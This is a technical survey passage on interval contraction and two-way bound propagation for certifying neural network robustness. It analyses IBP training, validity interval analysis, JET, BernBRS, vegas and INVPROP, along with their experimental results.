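Contraction starts only if one neuron's swing is larger than the shortfall, the part of the margin's interval below zero. If the bounds are very loose, the interval extends about as far below zero as above it, so one neuron's swing would have to be about half the interval's width.

The tightness figures allow a more precise estimate, which is an inference and not a measurement of actual swings. It assumes that no ReLU changes state inside the forward box and that the margin's bounds are as tight as those of the outputs in the table. Let c be the margin at the unperturbed input, and let R be the radius of the margin's forward interval, so that the interval is [c − R, c + R]. With tightness τ, the true radius is τR, and the input is robust exactly when c > τR. The share of the interval below zero is (R − c)/(2R), which for a robust input is less than

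(1 − τ)/2.

Inputs that are only just robust come close to this limit. For them, one neuron would have to supply the following share of the interval:

- almost 50% with adversarial training at 2/255
- about 41% with SABR at 2/255
- about 10% with IBP at 2/255
- about 1.2% with IBP at 8/255.

A larger margin helps little when the bounds are very loose. With adversarial training at 2/255, even an input with 100 times the margin needed for robustness would require a neuron with a 45% share. The average share in a last hidden layer of 500 neurons is 0.2%. The IBP-trained network at 8/255 would require a neuron with about six times that average, which is plausible, but the adversarially trained network would require one with about 250 times the average.

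The assumption about ReLUs fails for the loosest networks, because wide forward intervals make many ReLUs look unstable, so the figures near 50% are rough. Even where contraction starts, the cuts must pass through the earlier layers before they can produce a certificate.

The same estimate limits how much contraction can increase the certified radius. Nurlanov and colleagues observe that, for classifiers with ordinary initial weights, the IBP margin bound worsens continuously as the radius grows. It therefore crosses zero at a single radius, the largest that IBP certifies. Just beyond that radius, the shortfall is close to zero and contraction can start. If the margin's forward interval grows in proportion to the input radius and the largest swing is a share p of its width, contraction can multiply the certified radius by at most

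1/(1 − 2p).

A neuron that supplies 1% of the width allows an increase of 2%, and one that supplies 10% allows 25%. A single neuron would have to supply about 39% of the width to match the factor of 4.6 that CROWN achieved on the ordinarily trained MNIST network. Contraction therefore seems unlikely to match linear bounds on such networks unless a few neurons dominate the margin.

In IBP-trained networks, contraction can start more easily, but there are few certificates left to gain. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) report that a complete verifier certified an IBP-trained seven-layer network on 55.99% of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2/255. The network withstood an attack on 56.10%, so at most 0.11% of the images remained undecided. Contraction might still save time. In *Rethinking Evaluation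 Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) spent 1,585 hours verifying SABR-trained networks at the same radius, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They argue that certified training should aim for networks that can be verified with little computation.

### Limits that training cannot remove

Forward IBP cannot certify every robust classifier, even though training can make its bounds tight. In one of two theorems on points with alternating labels, Mirman and colleagues place points at −2, 0 and 2 with labels −, + and −, and ask for a certificate at every radius below 1. Because the regions meet at −1 and 1, the network's output must be 0 at both. They prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the interval bound over some smaller interval strictly between them includes that output. The forward bound over some interval around 0 therefore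 includes 0, so that interval's certificate fails whatever the network's architecture or training method.

Two-way propagation does avoid it, with the network

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|.

This is a rescaled version of the earlier absolute-value network. On [−a, a], forward IBP proves robustness only for a < 1/2, while one backward pass proves it for every a < 1. Forward IBP already certifies the points at −2 and 2, so the impossibility result does not extend to two-way propagation.

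The other theorem limits how many alternating points forward IBP can certify when the network has one hidden layer. The backward pass may help much less here. Consider the zigzag network

f(x) = −1 + ReLU(x − 2) − 2·ReLU(x − 4) + 2·ReLU(x − 6) − …,

with one ReLU for each of the points 2, 4, 6 and so on. It classifies all of them robustly at any radius a below 1. Around the j-th point, the forward lower bound on the margin is 1 − (2j − 1)a, because the looseness of all the earlier ReLUs adds up. No swing exceeds 4a. The backward pass can therefore certify at most two more points than forward IBP, however many points there are. At a radius of 0.1, forward IBP certifies the first five and two-way propagation at most the first seven. This calculation covers only one network, and a different design might do better.

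### Training with tighter bounds

If training on IBP bounds makes them tight, training on two-way bounds might produce networks that suit two-way propagation. The comparisons by Jovanović, Mao, Balauca, Kaulen and their colleagues don't include any method that trains on two-way bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes forward IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* also uses forward IBP bounds, as penalties during training. Albool and Shoukry alternate forward and backward steps, but only to analyse an already trained network. Results for other bounds tighter than IBP suggest that training on two-way bounds could be difficult.

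Jovanović and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with five kinds of bounds and used the same bounds to certify them. The second column gives the area under the curve described above, measured on the ordinarily trained network. A larger area means tighter bounds.

| Bounds | Area under the curve | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
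| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The loosest bounds produced the most certificates. If one method's bounds are always at least as tight as another's, the best possible network for the tighter method has at least as many certificates. hBox's bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's, yet hBox produced fewer certificates, so better weights must have existed for hBox that the optimisation failed to find.

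Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to the discontinuity and sensitivity of the training loss. For the one-neuron network ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x in [−1, 1], CROWN's lower bound drops from 1 to about 0 as the weight w rises past 0, because the method switches to a different line as the ReLU's lower bound. The gradients used in training do not reflect such a jump. The loss is sensitive because the bound is a complicated function of the weights, so the optimiser may get stuck in poor local optima.

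In a further experiment, the researchers varied the discontinuity by widening every IBP interval before each ReLU, either by a fixed amount or by a smaller amount that jumped as the interval changed. With a fixed widening of 1 at each end, training on MNIST reached 80.0% certified accuracy. Both jumping versions had tighter bounds than the fixed version, but the one with few jumps reached 81.8% and the one with many jumps only 57.0%. The benefit of tighter bounds therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but the harm from many jumps was far greater than the benefit.

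Two-way bounds can also jump when a weight changes slightly. An example is the margin c − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where x is in [−1, 1] and c is a weight. When c = 1, one run with the assumption "margin ≤ 0" does not narrow any interval and leaves the lower bound at −1. For any c slightly above 1, the run ends with an empty box, so the bound jumps to at least 0. The jump occurs because a lower limit on a ReLU's output carries over to its input only when that limit is positive. The threshold search removes the jump in this example, since its bound is c − 1, but it takes several runs for each training image and wrong class.

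Later work has made tighter bounds usable in some settings. Balauca and colleagues smooth the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which removes discontinuities and flattens poor local optima. One version uses only the values of the loss, not its gradient, so it could in principle also train on two-way bounds. With a small network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached 38.95% certified accuracy using DeepPoly bounds, compared with 37.69% for ordinary IBP training. At 8/255, it reached 22.19%, while IBP reached 25.72%.

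A faster version that does use gradients reached 59.34% at 2/255 on a larger five-layer network, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP, a method that combines IBP bounds with adversarial training. But DeepPoly required too much computation for the standard seven-layer network, on which MTL-IBP reached 63.24%.

IBP remains the usual choice for training, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), while complete verifiers use tighter bounds. Kaulen and colleagues tuned plain IBP and three later IBP-based methods with the same search procedure and 300 trials per method and benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods produced some of the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, with small differences between them. At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP produced any of the best trade-offs. These two methods rely less on tight interval bounds,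 so the best networks at small radii probably have more looseness to remove, but they are also less likely to meet the shortfall condition.

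## Experiments with two-way interval propagation

Few experiments run interval contraction through a neural network, and none described here compares forward IBP with two-way propagation on a trained image classifier while keeping everything else the same. The closest is a test on a network with two hidden neurons, where the backward pass removes most of the looseness in the bounds. The larger studies combine contraction with linear programming, linear bounds or splitting and never test their methods without contraction, so its contribution to their results can only be estimated, mainly with the shortfall condition.

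### Validity interval analysis

Validity interval analysis is Thrun's version of two-way propagation. Each neuron has an interval of permitted activations, which is [0, 1] for a sigmoid neuron if nothing more is known. For one layer of weights at a time, the method maps the output intervals back through the inverse sigmoid to get linear limits on the weighted sums. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest value that each of the layer's input and output neurons can take, given these limits and the input intervals. Repeating this step over all layers carries information in both directions.

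Thrun's intervals are never wider than those from row-by-row contraction, so plain two-way propagation could not have proved more than Thrun did on the same networks.

Thrun's main test used a network with five hidden neurons, trained on 8,192 examples, that predicts the position of a robot arm from its joint angles. The arm stands on a table, and a joint configuration is safe if the tip of the arm stays above the table. He started from a single random configuration, for which the proof is trivial, and widened the interval for each joint in small steps as long as the analysis could refute the opposite class. This is much like searching for the largest certified radius, except that each side of the box can grow separately.

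Some of the resulting boxes were large. One search started from joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20° and ended with the rule that the arm is safe whenever the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. The search removed eight of the ten initial limits, and the rule covers 17.1% of all configurations. Coverage then grew slowly, because boxes near the boundary between safe and unsafe configurations stay small. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space on average, the first 100 covered 47.8%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%.

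Thrun gives no results for a forward pass alone, so some or even most of these rules may not have needed the backward step. The network is also unusually favourable to contraction. With five hidden neurons, each neuron's swing averages 20% of the width of an output's interval before the sigmoid, compared with 0.2% in a layer of 500. Even so, Thrun lists treating layers separately as a weakness, because it makes the intervals too wide and can prevent the method from confirming a correct rule.

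He also reports reasonably fast convergence in all his experiments. *On the convergence of validity interval analysis* (Maire, 2000) supports this with a proof that the refinement converges in one run for a network with a single layer of weights, and at an exponential rate on average for networks with several layers. At an exponential rate, the remaining distance to the fixpoint typically shrinks by some factor in each round. Because this rate is an average, there can still be slow cases such as the twin neurons, whose interval loses the same small amount in every round.

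### A direct comparison on the XOR network

Forets and Schilling repeated a test from Thrun's longer technical report of the same year. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden sigmoid neurons and one sigmoid output. Its training target was exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. With the published weights, the network outputs about 0.21 at (0, 0), 0.82 at (1, 0), 0.78 at (0, 1) and 0.17 at (1, 1).

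There are five tests, each with different limits on the inputs and sometimes on the output. Two of them allow a comparison with the forward pass:

- In the first test, both inputs have limits and the output has none. The output interval is [0.51, 0.79], and the forward pass alone gives the same result.
- In the third test, the first input has limits, the second can take any value from 0 to 1, and the output must be at least 0.5. The forward pass gives [0.5, 0.94] for the output, while two-way propagation gives [0.5, 0.86] and also limits the second input to [0, 0.41].

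The first result was inevitable because, without a condition on the output, the forward box is already a fixpoint and a backward pass cannot tighten it.

The paper prints the range of the first input x₁ as [0, 2] in the first and third tests, which is an error because the inputs only go up to 1. Even if we cut this range to [0, 1], both printed statements are false. The input (1, 1) would belong to the first test, but its output is 0.17, which is outside the printed range of 0.51 to 0.79. The input (0, 1) would belong to the third test and its output of 0.78 meets the condition there, but its second input is far above the printed limit of 0.41. We reconstructed the range of x₁ as [0, 0.2] in the first test and [0.8, 1] in the third, which gives a good match with the printed results when we recalculate from the weights.

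We can use the reconstructed range to follow the third test round by round. Each round consists of a backward pass and a forward pass under the condition that the output is at least 0.5.

| Rounds | Upper bound on the second input | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward IBP) | 1 | 0.931 |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.867 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.408 | 0.850 |

The bound on the second input approaches 0.404. From the second round on, its distance from this limit shrinks by a factor of six to eight per round. Maire proved this kind of convergence for the average case.

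The bound of 0.850 holds for every input in the test's range, including those that fail the condition, because their outputs are below 0.5. The true maximum is about 0.822, at the input (1, 0). Three rounds therefore remove about three quarters of the forward bound's looseness.

A threshold search does even better. Forward IBP cannot prove that the output stays below 0.825, because its upper bound is 0.931. Assuming that the output is at least 0.825 leads to an empty box in the second round, which proves the property even though it holds by a margin of only 0.003. So on this network, the backward pass can certify nearly every true upper bound on the output.

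The shortfall condition explains why. The first hidden neuron contributes 78% of the width of the output's interval before the final sigmoid, and the second contributes 22%. The slack at a threshold of 0.825 is about 21% of this width, slightly less than the second neuron's contribution. Both hidden neurons therefore narrow at once, and because they share both inputs, their limits soon conflict. In a last hidden layer with hundreds of neurons, a slack of 21% would usually prevent any contraction.

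An empty box can result from forward IBP alone. In the fifth test, Forets and Schilling limit both inputs and again require an output of at least 0.5, and the intervals become empty in the first round. The input range is printed as another [0, 2], which probably means [0, 0.2]. If both inputs lie in [0, 0.2], forward IBP already shows that the output is at most 0.376, so the contradiction appears before any backward step.

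The same holds for a proof elsewhere in the paper, which uses exact inversion instead of intervals to show that a network trained to compute x²/20 never outputs a negative number. The last layer adds 0.33 to a sum of ReLU outputs with positive weights, so a single forward step shows that the output is at least 0.33.

Forets and Schilling also measured how much computation intervals save in the backward direction. On a small network with leaky ReLUs, which slope slightly for negative inputs instead of being flat, they computed the set of inputs that lead to a given box of outputs. Replacing the exact inverse of each activation with an interval made the calculation about 100 times as fast, but the resulting set was visibly larger. The exact method has to follow every combination of active and inactive neurons, so the difference in speed would grow quickly with the size of the network.

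### Output limits in mixed-integer models

Researchers in optimisation have studied a similar question because they use trained networks as parts of larger problems. For example, a network may replace a slow simulation of an oil well, and other parts of the problem limit its output. Like the negated property in verification, these limits may rule out values that the forward pass allows.

*ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* tests how far such limits carry backward. As described earlier, a limit of [−1, 1] excluded no output of its ten small random networks and left the exact bounds unchanged. The experiment then tightened the limit in steps until the output had to be exactly 0, and compared five ways of bounding the neurons:

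- Forward interval propagation gave an average width of 3.66 at both extremes, because it ignores the output limit.
- Linear programming with relaxed ReLUs gave 1.94 for the loose limit and 1.91 for the strict one.
- An exact method that considers only the layers up to each neuron gave 1.26 both times, because it too ignores the limit.
- A mixed method treats the ReLUs before each neuron exactly and relaxes the later ones. It could use the output limit but gained little from it.
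- An exact method that considers the whole network was the only one whose intervals became much narrower.

Under the loose output limit, the linear programme's intervals were 47% narrower than the forward ones, mostly because of its tighter relaxation. Tightening the limit to 0 narrowed them by only another 1.4%. These figures do not fully separate the effect of the relaxation from that of the limit, because a relaxed network can produce outputs outside [−1, 1] that the real one cannot, and the loose limit may already have removed some of these.

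The exact method's success shows that the output limit contains useful information about the neurons. The mixed method loses most of this information even though it treats all the earlier ReLUs exactly, so the loss must occur in the relaxed layers between the neuron and the output.

The experiment did not include a two-way interval method, but the shortfall condition gives a rough idea of how one would have performed. If the forward interval of the output is roughly centred on 0, requiring an output of 0 leaves a slack of about half the width on each side. For interval contraction to narrow anything, one of the ten neurons in the last hidden layer would then have to supply about half of the width, compared with an average of 10%. This would probably not happen on most of these networks.

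Later work on the same kind of problem has not filled this gap. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* discusses two options, forward intervals and optimisation-based tightening, and chooses the first because it is popular. It does not discuss two-way intervals, which would take more computation than the first but less than the second.

### JET and false certificates from rounding

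Among modern verifiers, the constraint solver JET comes closest to plain two-way propagation. Yi-Nung Tsao and Pierre Talbot present it in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (July 2026). JET searches for an input that satisfies both the network's equations and the negated property. It extends Turbo, a GPU-based integer solver, to real numbers.

JET first breaks every constraint into pieces with at most three variables, such as x = y + z, because small pieces of the same shape suit a graphics processor. Since each input of a neuron occurs only once in its row, the pieces together can reach the same intervals as a contractor for the whole row. But a neuron with 100 inputs needs about 200 pieces if every product and every addition is a separate constraint.

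After propagation, JET evaluates the network at the midpoint of the remaining input box. If this point violates the property, JET returns it as a counterexample. If not, JET halves the widest input interval and continues with both halves. It never splits on hidden neurons, because the inputs determine their values. If a box's widest interval shrinks to 10⁻⁶ without a decision, JET counts the box as unknown.

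Computers store real numbers with limited precision, so nearly every operation introduces a small rounding error. Unlike most verifiers, JET rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, so its intervals always contain the exact result.

Rounding matters for contraction because an empty box counts as a certificate. Suppose a computer rounds each number to the nearest thousandth, and two constraints require x ≥ 2/3 and x ≤ 1/3 + 1/3. The point x = 2/3 satisfies both, but the computer stores the lower limit as 0.667 and calculates the upper limit as 0.333 + 0.333 = 0.666. The interval is then empty, so the solver reports that no solution exists. If x = 2/3 is an adversarial input, the solver has certified a vulnerable network. Outward rounding gives the interval [0.666, 0.668], which contains the solution.

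Forward IBP can make the same mistake, but only if its final bound on the margin is very close to zero. Two-way propagation checks thousands of intervals in every round, and wrongly emptying any one of them causes the mistake. Contraction also tends to shrink the box around the violating inputs, which it must not lose. In the earlier network with margin 1 − x, the only violation is at x = 1, and the interval around it shrinks by a third per round. After about 41 rounds, the interval is as narrow as the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, and rounding in the wrong direction can empty it.

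The experiment with JET uses only 9 of the 100 problems in SAT-ReLU, a VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark that consists of networks with one hidden layer. Half of the full benchmark's problems have a counterexample. Each verifier had five minutes per problem, and Tsao and Talbot switched off all separate attacks so that counterexamples had to come from the solver itself. The comparison includes α,β-CROWN and three other verifiers. NeuralSAT combines logical search with linear reasoning, Marabou uses linear constraints, and PyRAT uses zonotopes, which are sets that keep track of linear dependencies between neurons.

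| Verifier | Correct counterexamples | Correct proofs | False proofs | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT, processor with outward rounding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN, processor | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

JET found two counterexamples, both on small networks, and timed out on the other seven problems. It gave no wrong answers, but it proved no properties either, so the experiment produced no robustness certificates from two-way propagation. The most informative result is on the one small problem without a counterexample. PyRAT proved it within the time limit, even with outward rounding, while JET failed to do so despite using both the backward step and splitting. On this problem at least, tracking dependencies between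 neurons helped more than propagating intervals backward.

The false proofs, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to rounding, show that the danger is real, although they come from methods other than interval contraction. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no mistakes on this benchmark in the competition, where α,β-CROWN ran with attacks and a mixed-integer solver. Outward rounding takes time, however. PyRAT has to switch the processor's rounding mode constantly, and it decided only one of nine problems with this safeguard.

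*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* gives two likely reasons for JET's timeouts, the large number of three-variable constraints and the looseness of intervals. The planned remedies are to break up affine rows differently and to use bounds that record how neurons depend on one another. The experiment does not show how much each cause contributes to the timeouts. The comparison also does not include a version of JET with the backward rules switched off, which would at least show whether contraction reduces the number of boxes enough to justify the extra computation.

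### BernBRS and the effect of neuron splitting

BernBRS, by Albool and Shoukry, is the largest experiment that includes interval contraction through every layer. It solves a slightly different problem from certification. It looks for all inputs in a box whose outputs meet a given condition. It returns an inner set, in which every input provably meets the condition, and an outer set, which provably contains every input in the box that meets it.

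Each neuron in these networks learns the shape of its polynomial activation during training. Contraction can pass backward through a neuron only if its polynomial is increasing or decreasing over the current interval. BernBRS has a quick test for this and leaves the interval unchanged if the neuron fails. Each round combines interval contraction with linear bounds, and BernBRS splits any cases that remain undecided.

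The image comparison uses networks with two to four hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Each network is tested on three images. For each image, the condition is that the margin exceeds its median over the box, so about half of the inputs in the box satisfy it. The baseline uses CROWN's linear bounds, splits only on inputs and has the same amount of time.

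BernBRS clearly outperformed the baseline, whose inner set was empty in all 108 runs and whose outer set was the entire box in 105. The inner set of BernBRS contained between 2% and 85% of the correct inputs, depending on the network. The shares were lowest for wide networks with certified training.

The main reason is probably how the two methods split the problem. The baseline made a median of 4,095 splits, enough to halve 12 inputs in every resulting case if the splits are spread evenly. But a digit image has 784 inputs and a colour image has 3,072, so almost all inputs kept their full range. If all inputs contribute equally, halving 12 of them narrows the bounds on a first-layer neuron by about 0.8% for digits and 0.2% for colour images.

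BernBRS mostly avoids this problem because it can split on neurons. When many inputs vary independently, a weighted sum of them rarely comes close to its extreme values. BernBRS therefore splits a neuron's interval into a narrow central part within four standard deviations of the mean and two tails that contain almost no inputs. According to a formula that Albool and Shoukry derive for random weights, the central part is about 10% as wide as the full interval for 784 inputs and about 5% for 3,072. One such split can cover many neurons, and each additional neuron adds only two cases.

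Contraction, by contrast, was unlikely to begin. With loose bounds, the median of the margin lies near the middle of its forward interval, so the slack is about half the interval's width. One neuron out of 100 to 500 would have to contribute about half of that width before its own interval narrowed. BernBRS also contracts the inputs, using a linear condition derived from the output, but a single pixel would have to contribute a similar share.

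Splitting a first-layer neuron does not help contraction reach the pixels either. Restricting the neuron to the central part of its range leaves a slack of more than half the original width, measured from either end. A pixel's interval would narrow only if that pixel contributed more than this slack to the neuron's width, and BernBRS does not apply this kind of split to neurons that depend so heavily on one input. Contraction can still start later, if the upper bound on the margin only just reaches the required value. This suggests that neuron splitting, rather than contraction, produced most of the lead on images.

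Only a run without contraction could confirm this, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices include one. Albool and Shoukry also do not state how many rounds of contraction they allowed. On the smallest four-layer digit network, BernBRS took about 13 milliseconds per case, compared with 1.7 for the baseline, but its running times include sampling and the more elaborate bounds as well as contraction.

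BernBRS runs on the software library PyTorch, and Tsao and Talbot point out that PyTorch offers no control over the direction of rounding. Albool and Shoukry instead checked every run on 20,000 random inputs and found none on the wrong side of either set. This check would catch a serious programming error, but it would probably miss a violation that rounding removed from a very thin interval.

Neuron splitting has less effect in a second experiment, where the task is to find the states from which a simulated running robot with 17 state variables will fall within 1 to 20 time steps. Albool and Shoukry combined the controller and a linear approximation of the robot's motion into a single network of up to 40 layers. Because the network has so few inputs, 99.6% of all splits halved an input, as in the baseline, and neuron splits of the kind described above occurred in only 19 of the 200 runs.

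BernBRS still did better. On the 185 boxes where the baseline could complete a larger run beyond the time limit, its inner set was never larger than that of BernBRS. Contraction is also a more plausible cause here than on images, because each of the 17 inputs supplies 6% of the width of a linear condition on average, compared with 0.03% for each input of a colour image. But the two methods also choose their splits differently, and BernBRS computes additional bounds at intermediate layers. Repeating these 200 runs with the interval contraction switched off, and again with only the linear condition on the inputs switched off, would measure what each contributes.

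## Experiments that use output constraints with tighter relaxations

Plain interval contraction rarely tightens any bounds on trained networks, because the shortfall usually exceeds the swing of every neuron. Linear bound propagation can rewrite the output condition as a linear condition on the inputs or on a hidden layer. A cut must still meet the shortfall condition, but the shortfall is now that of the linear bound, which is usually much smaller, and the condition does not have to hold at every layer in between.

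Running the same tight method with and without the output constraint would separate the effect of the backward information from the effect of the tighter bounds. Three studies come close to this comparison, using DeepPoly bounds, optimised linear bounds and zonotopes.

### Forward and backward passes for job schedulers

*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* presents a verifier called vegas, which mainly targets Decima. Decima is a neural network that decides which computing job a cluster should run next. It reads the jobs as graphs and passes messages along their edges. Written out as an ordinary network, Decima has about 140 layers, and forward bounds become very loose over that many layers.

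vegas starts with a forward pass that computes DeepPoly bounds. The backward pass then goes from the output to the first hidden layer and solves two linear programmes for every neuron, one for its smallest possible value and one for its largest. Each programme contains linear relaxations of all the later layers, their current intervals and the negated property. The next forward pass uses the narrowed intervals, and the two passes alternate until a round no longer makes any additional activation stable. This usually takes at most six rounds.

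At the last hidden layer, such a programme can do little more than interval contraction, because only the final affine layer and the negated property come after that layer. Its advantage comes at earlier layers, where terms from several later layers can cancel.

A small example shows the steps. The network has two inputs in [0, 1], two hidden layers of two neurons and two output scores. Its activations are Leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.1 for negative values. With p and q for the last two hidden neurons, the scores are

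s₁ = −p − q and s₂ = p + 2q + 2,

and the aim is to prove that s₂ is always larger than s₁. DeepPoly allows s₁ to be as high as 1 and s₂ as low as −2, so the forward pass is inconclusive. The backward pass assumes s₁ ≥ s₂:

- Since s₁ is at most 1, s₂ is also at most 1, so p + 2q ≤ −1.
- The forward pass gave p ≥ −0.45, so q can be at most −0.275. (The paper prints the bound on p as −0.045, but only −0.45 fits this result.)
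- The forward pass also gave q ≥ −0.3, so q lies in [−0.3, −0.275]. Its activation is now stable, and a linear function describes it exactly.
- One layer further back, the same procedure requires a neuron to lie in [−7.5, −1.5]. This neuron applies a Leaky ReLU to the sum of the two inputs, so it cannot be negative, and the contradiction proves the property.

However, this example doesn't need the backward pass. With p ≥ −0.45 and q ≥ −0.3, plain interval arithmetic on the last layer gives s₁ ≤ 0.75 and s₂ ≥ 0.95, which already proves the property. DeepPoly fails to prove it because it substitutes all the way back to the inputs, which can give looser bounds than one interval step from the last hidden layer. A verifier can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one with almost no extra computation. If the forward baseline in the experiments also lacks this interval step, adding it would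 remove part of the measured gain.

The first set of problems tests whether the job scheduler Decima is strategy-proof, meaning that users cannot get their jobs scheduled earlier by overstating how much work the jobs contain. The second set tests ordinary robustness on two adversarially trained networks for MNIST digits, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer and a perturbation radius of 0.02. The table shows how many properties each version proved without a complete solver.

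| Problems | Forward pass only | One backward pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler with 5 jobs (66 problems) | 0 | 22 | 25 |
| Scheduler with 10 jobs (232 problems) | 0 | 83 | 94 |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers (100 images) | 31 | 52 | 56 |
| MNIST, 8 hidden layers (100 images) | 24 | 43 | 46 |

Across the two MNIST networks, the number of certificates rose from 55 to 102. The average time per certified image rose from 0.9 to 2.4 seconds on the smaller network and from 1.5 to 3.8 seconds on the larger one. The zeros for the scheduler partly reflect the choice of problems, in which users could overstate their work by a factor of up to 8. The limit was set that high because the forward pass alone could prove most properties below 1.5.

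This is the largest gain in certificates in any of the three studies, and most of it probably comes from the output condition, which is the negated property. Everything else in the linear programmes is information that the forward pass has already used, so without the output condition they could do little to tighten the bounds. However, the experiment did not test the programmes without it. The result is also weak evidence about plain intervals, because both the forward bounds and the backward programmes are much tighter than interval propagation.

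The gain was smaller when vegas could pass undecided problems to the complete solver Gurobi, with a limit of one hour per problem. The permitted overstatement was now a factor of 20. With the forward pass alone, vegas solved 233 of the 298 scheduler problems. It solved 270 with one backward pass and 275 with repeated passes. These totals include both proofs and counterexamples.

Adding one backward pass did not increase the total time, since it reduced the solver's work. For the problems with ten jobs, the average time per solved problem was 221 seconds with the forward pass alone and 206 seconds with one backward pass. Repeating the passes raised the average to 324 seconds and solved only two more problems. Repeated passes helped more when the time limit was longer. On the 23 hardest problems, with a two-hour limit, vegas solved four with repeated passes and one with a single backward pass.

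Both parts of this method are now out of date. α-CROWN's optimised slopes have replaced DeepPoly's fixed rule, and solving two linear programmes per neuron with a general-purpose solver takes too long for large networks.

### How INVPROP includes the output condition

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, a method that uses the output condition without a linear-programming solver. It adds the condition to ordinary linear bound propagation through a Lagrange multiplier.

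Suppose the aim is an upper bound on a hidden neuron z that holds for every input with m ≤ 0. For such inputs, −γm is never negative if γ ≥ 0, so

z ≤ z − γm.

INVPROP bounds the right-hand side over the whole input box by back-substitution. The multiplier γ sets the weight of the output condition. With γ = 0, the method is the same as forward linear bound propagation. A positive γ can let terms in z and m cancel. Gradient ascent optimizes γ together with the slopes of the ReLU lines, separately for each neuron's lower and upper bounds. As with interval contraction, the narrowed bounds hold only for violating inputs.

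A toy network from the paper shows the effect. It computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1)

for x in [−2, 2], and the output condition is 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.02. Only inputs in [0, 0.01] satisfy it. To find the upper end, use the fact that a ReLU's output is never smaller than its input, which gives y ≥ 2x + 1. For inputs with y ≤ 1.02,

x ≤ x + γ(1.02 − y) ≤ (1 − 2γ)x + 0.02γ.

With γ = 0, the bound is 2, the original upper end. With γ = 1/2, x disappears from the right-hand side and the bound is 0.01, which is exact.

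The lower end takes several rounds because it depends on the top edges of the triangles, which depend on the current intervals. The best lower bound from the relaxation is −1.2 in the first round, about −0.014 in the second and −0.004 in the third, approaching 0. Kotha and colleagues stress that this repetition is essential. Forward bound propagation needs only one pass because the bounds on each layer depend only on earlier layers, but with an output condition they depend on the bounds on all the other layers.

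Kotha and colleagues compare the exact interval in this example with the bounds from the constraints on each side of the neuron alone. The constraints before the neuron give [−2, 2], and those after it give only x ≤ 1.02. But plain two-way propagation also combines both sides. Its first round lowers the upper end to 0.02, because ReLU(x + 1) can be at most 1.02. Its second round raises the lower end to −0.02, and then it stops. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining the two directions, and the linear bounds only reduce the final width from 0.04 to 0.01. However, the example has one input and two hidden neurons, which makes it as favourable to interval contraction as the XOR network.

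### What INVPROP added to robustness verification

The robustness experiments add INVPROP to α,β-CROWN. The first experiment tests four MNIST networks on 50 images each, with a five-minute limit per image. It also includes published results for DeepSRGR, an earlier method that uses a linear-programming solver to add the output condition.

| Layers × neurons | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
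|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 × 100 | 31 | 38 | 39 |
| 6 × 200 | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| 9 × 200 | 36 | 37 | 40 |

INVPROP raised the total from 149 to 154 certificates out of 200 images. It also reduced the average running time on three of the four networks, with the largest drop from 5.4 to 1.0 seconds, but increased it from 6.7 to 8.7 seconds on the 6 × 100 network. DeepSRGR's average times ranged from 781 to 8,960 seconds, but it certified one more image than INVPROP on the 6 × 200 network, possibly because it ran without a time limit.

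The second test uses a 167,000-neuron network that detects objects in images. α,β-CROWN proved 348 of the 464 properties without tightening any hidden bounds, so Kotha and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with and without INVPROP on the other 116. α,β-CROWN alone proved 48 of these, and adding INVPROP raised the number to 54 and made almost all the proofs faster.

This benchmark suits the method particularly well because a counterexample has to meet several output conditions at once, which together exclude more values than the single condition for one wrong class in ordinary classification. Kotha and colleagues also applied INVPROP only to the last two hidden layers for which α,β-CROWN computes bounds. Tightening the bounds for every layer would take computation that grows quadratically with network depth, while the computation for forward verification grows linearly.

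These gains are easier to attribute to the output constraints than those of vegas because both versions use the same relaxation and the same search. However, INVPROP also spends more time optimising the hidden bounds, which could tighten them a little even without output constraints. Running the same optimisation with γ fixed at 0 would separate the two effects. The extra time counts toward the five-minute limit, so the additional certificates are still a practical gain.

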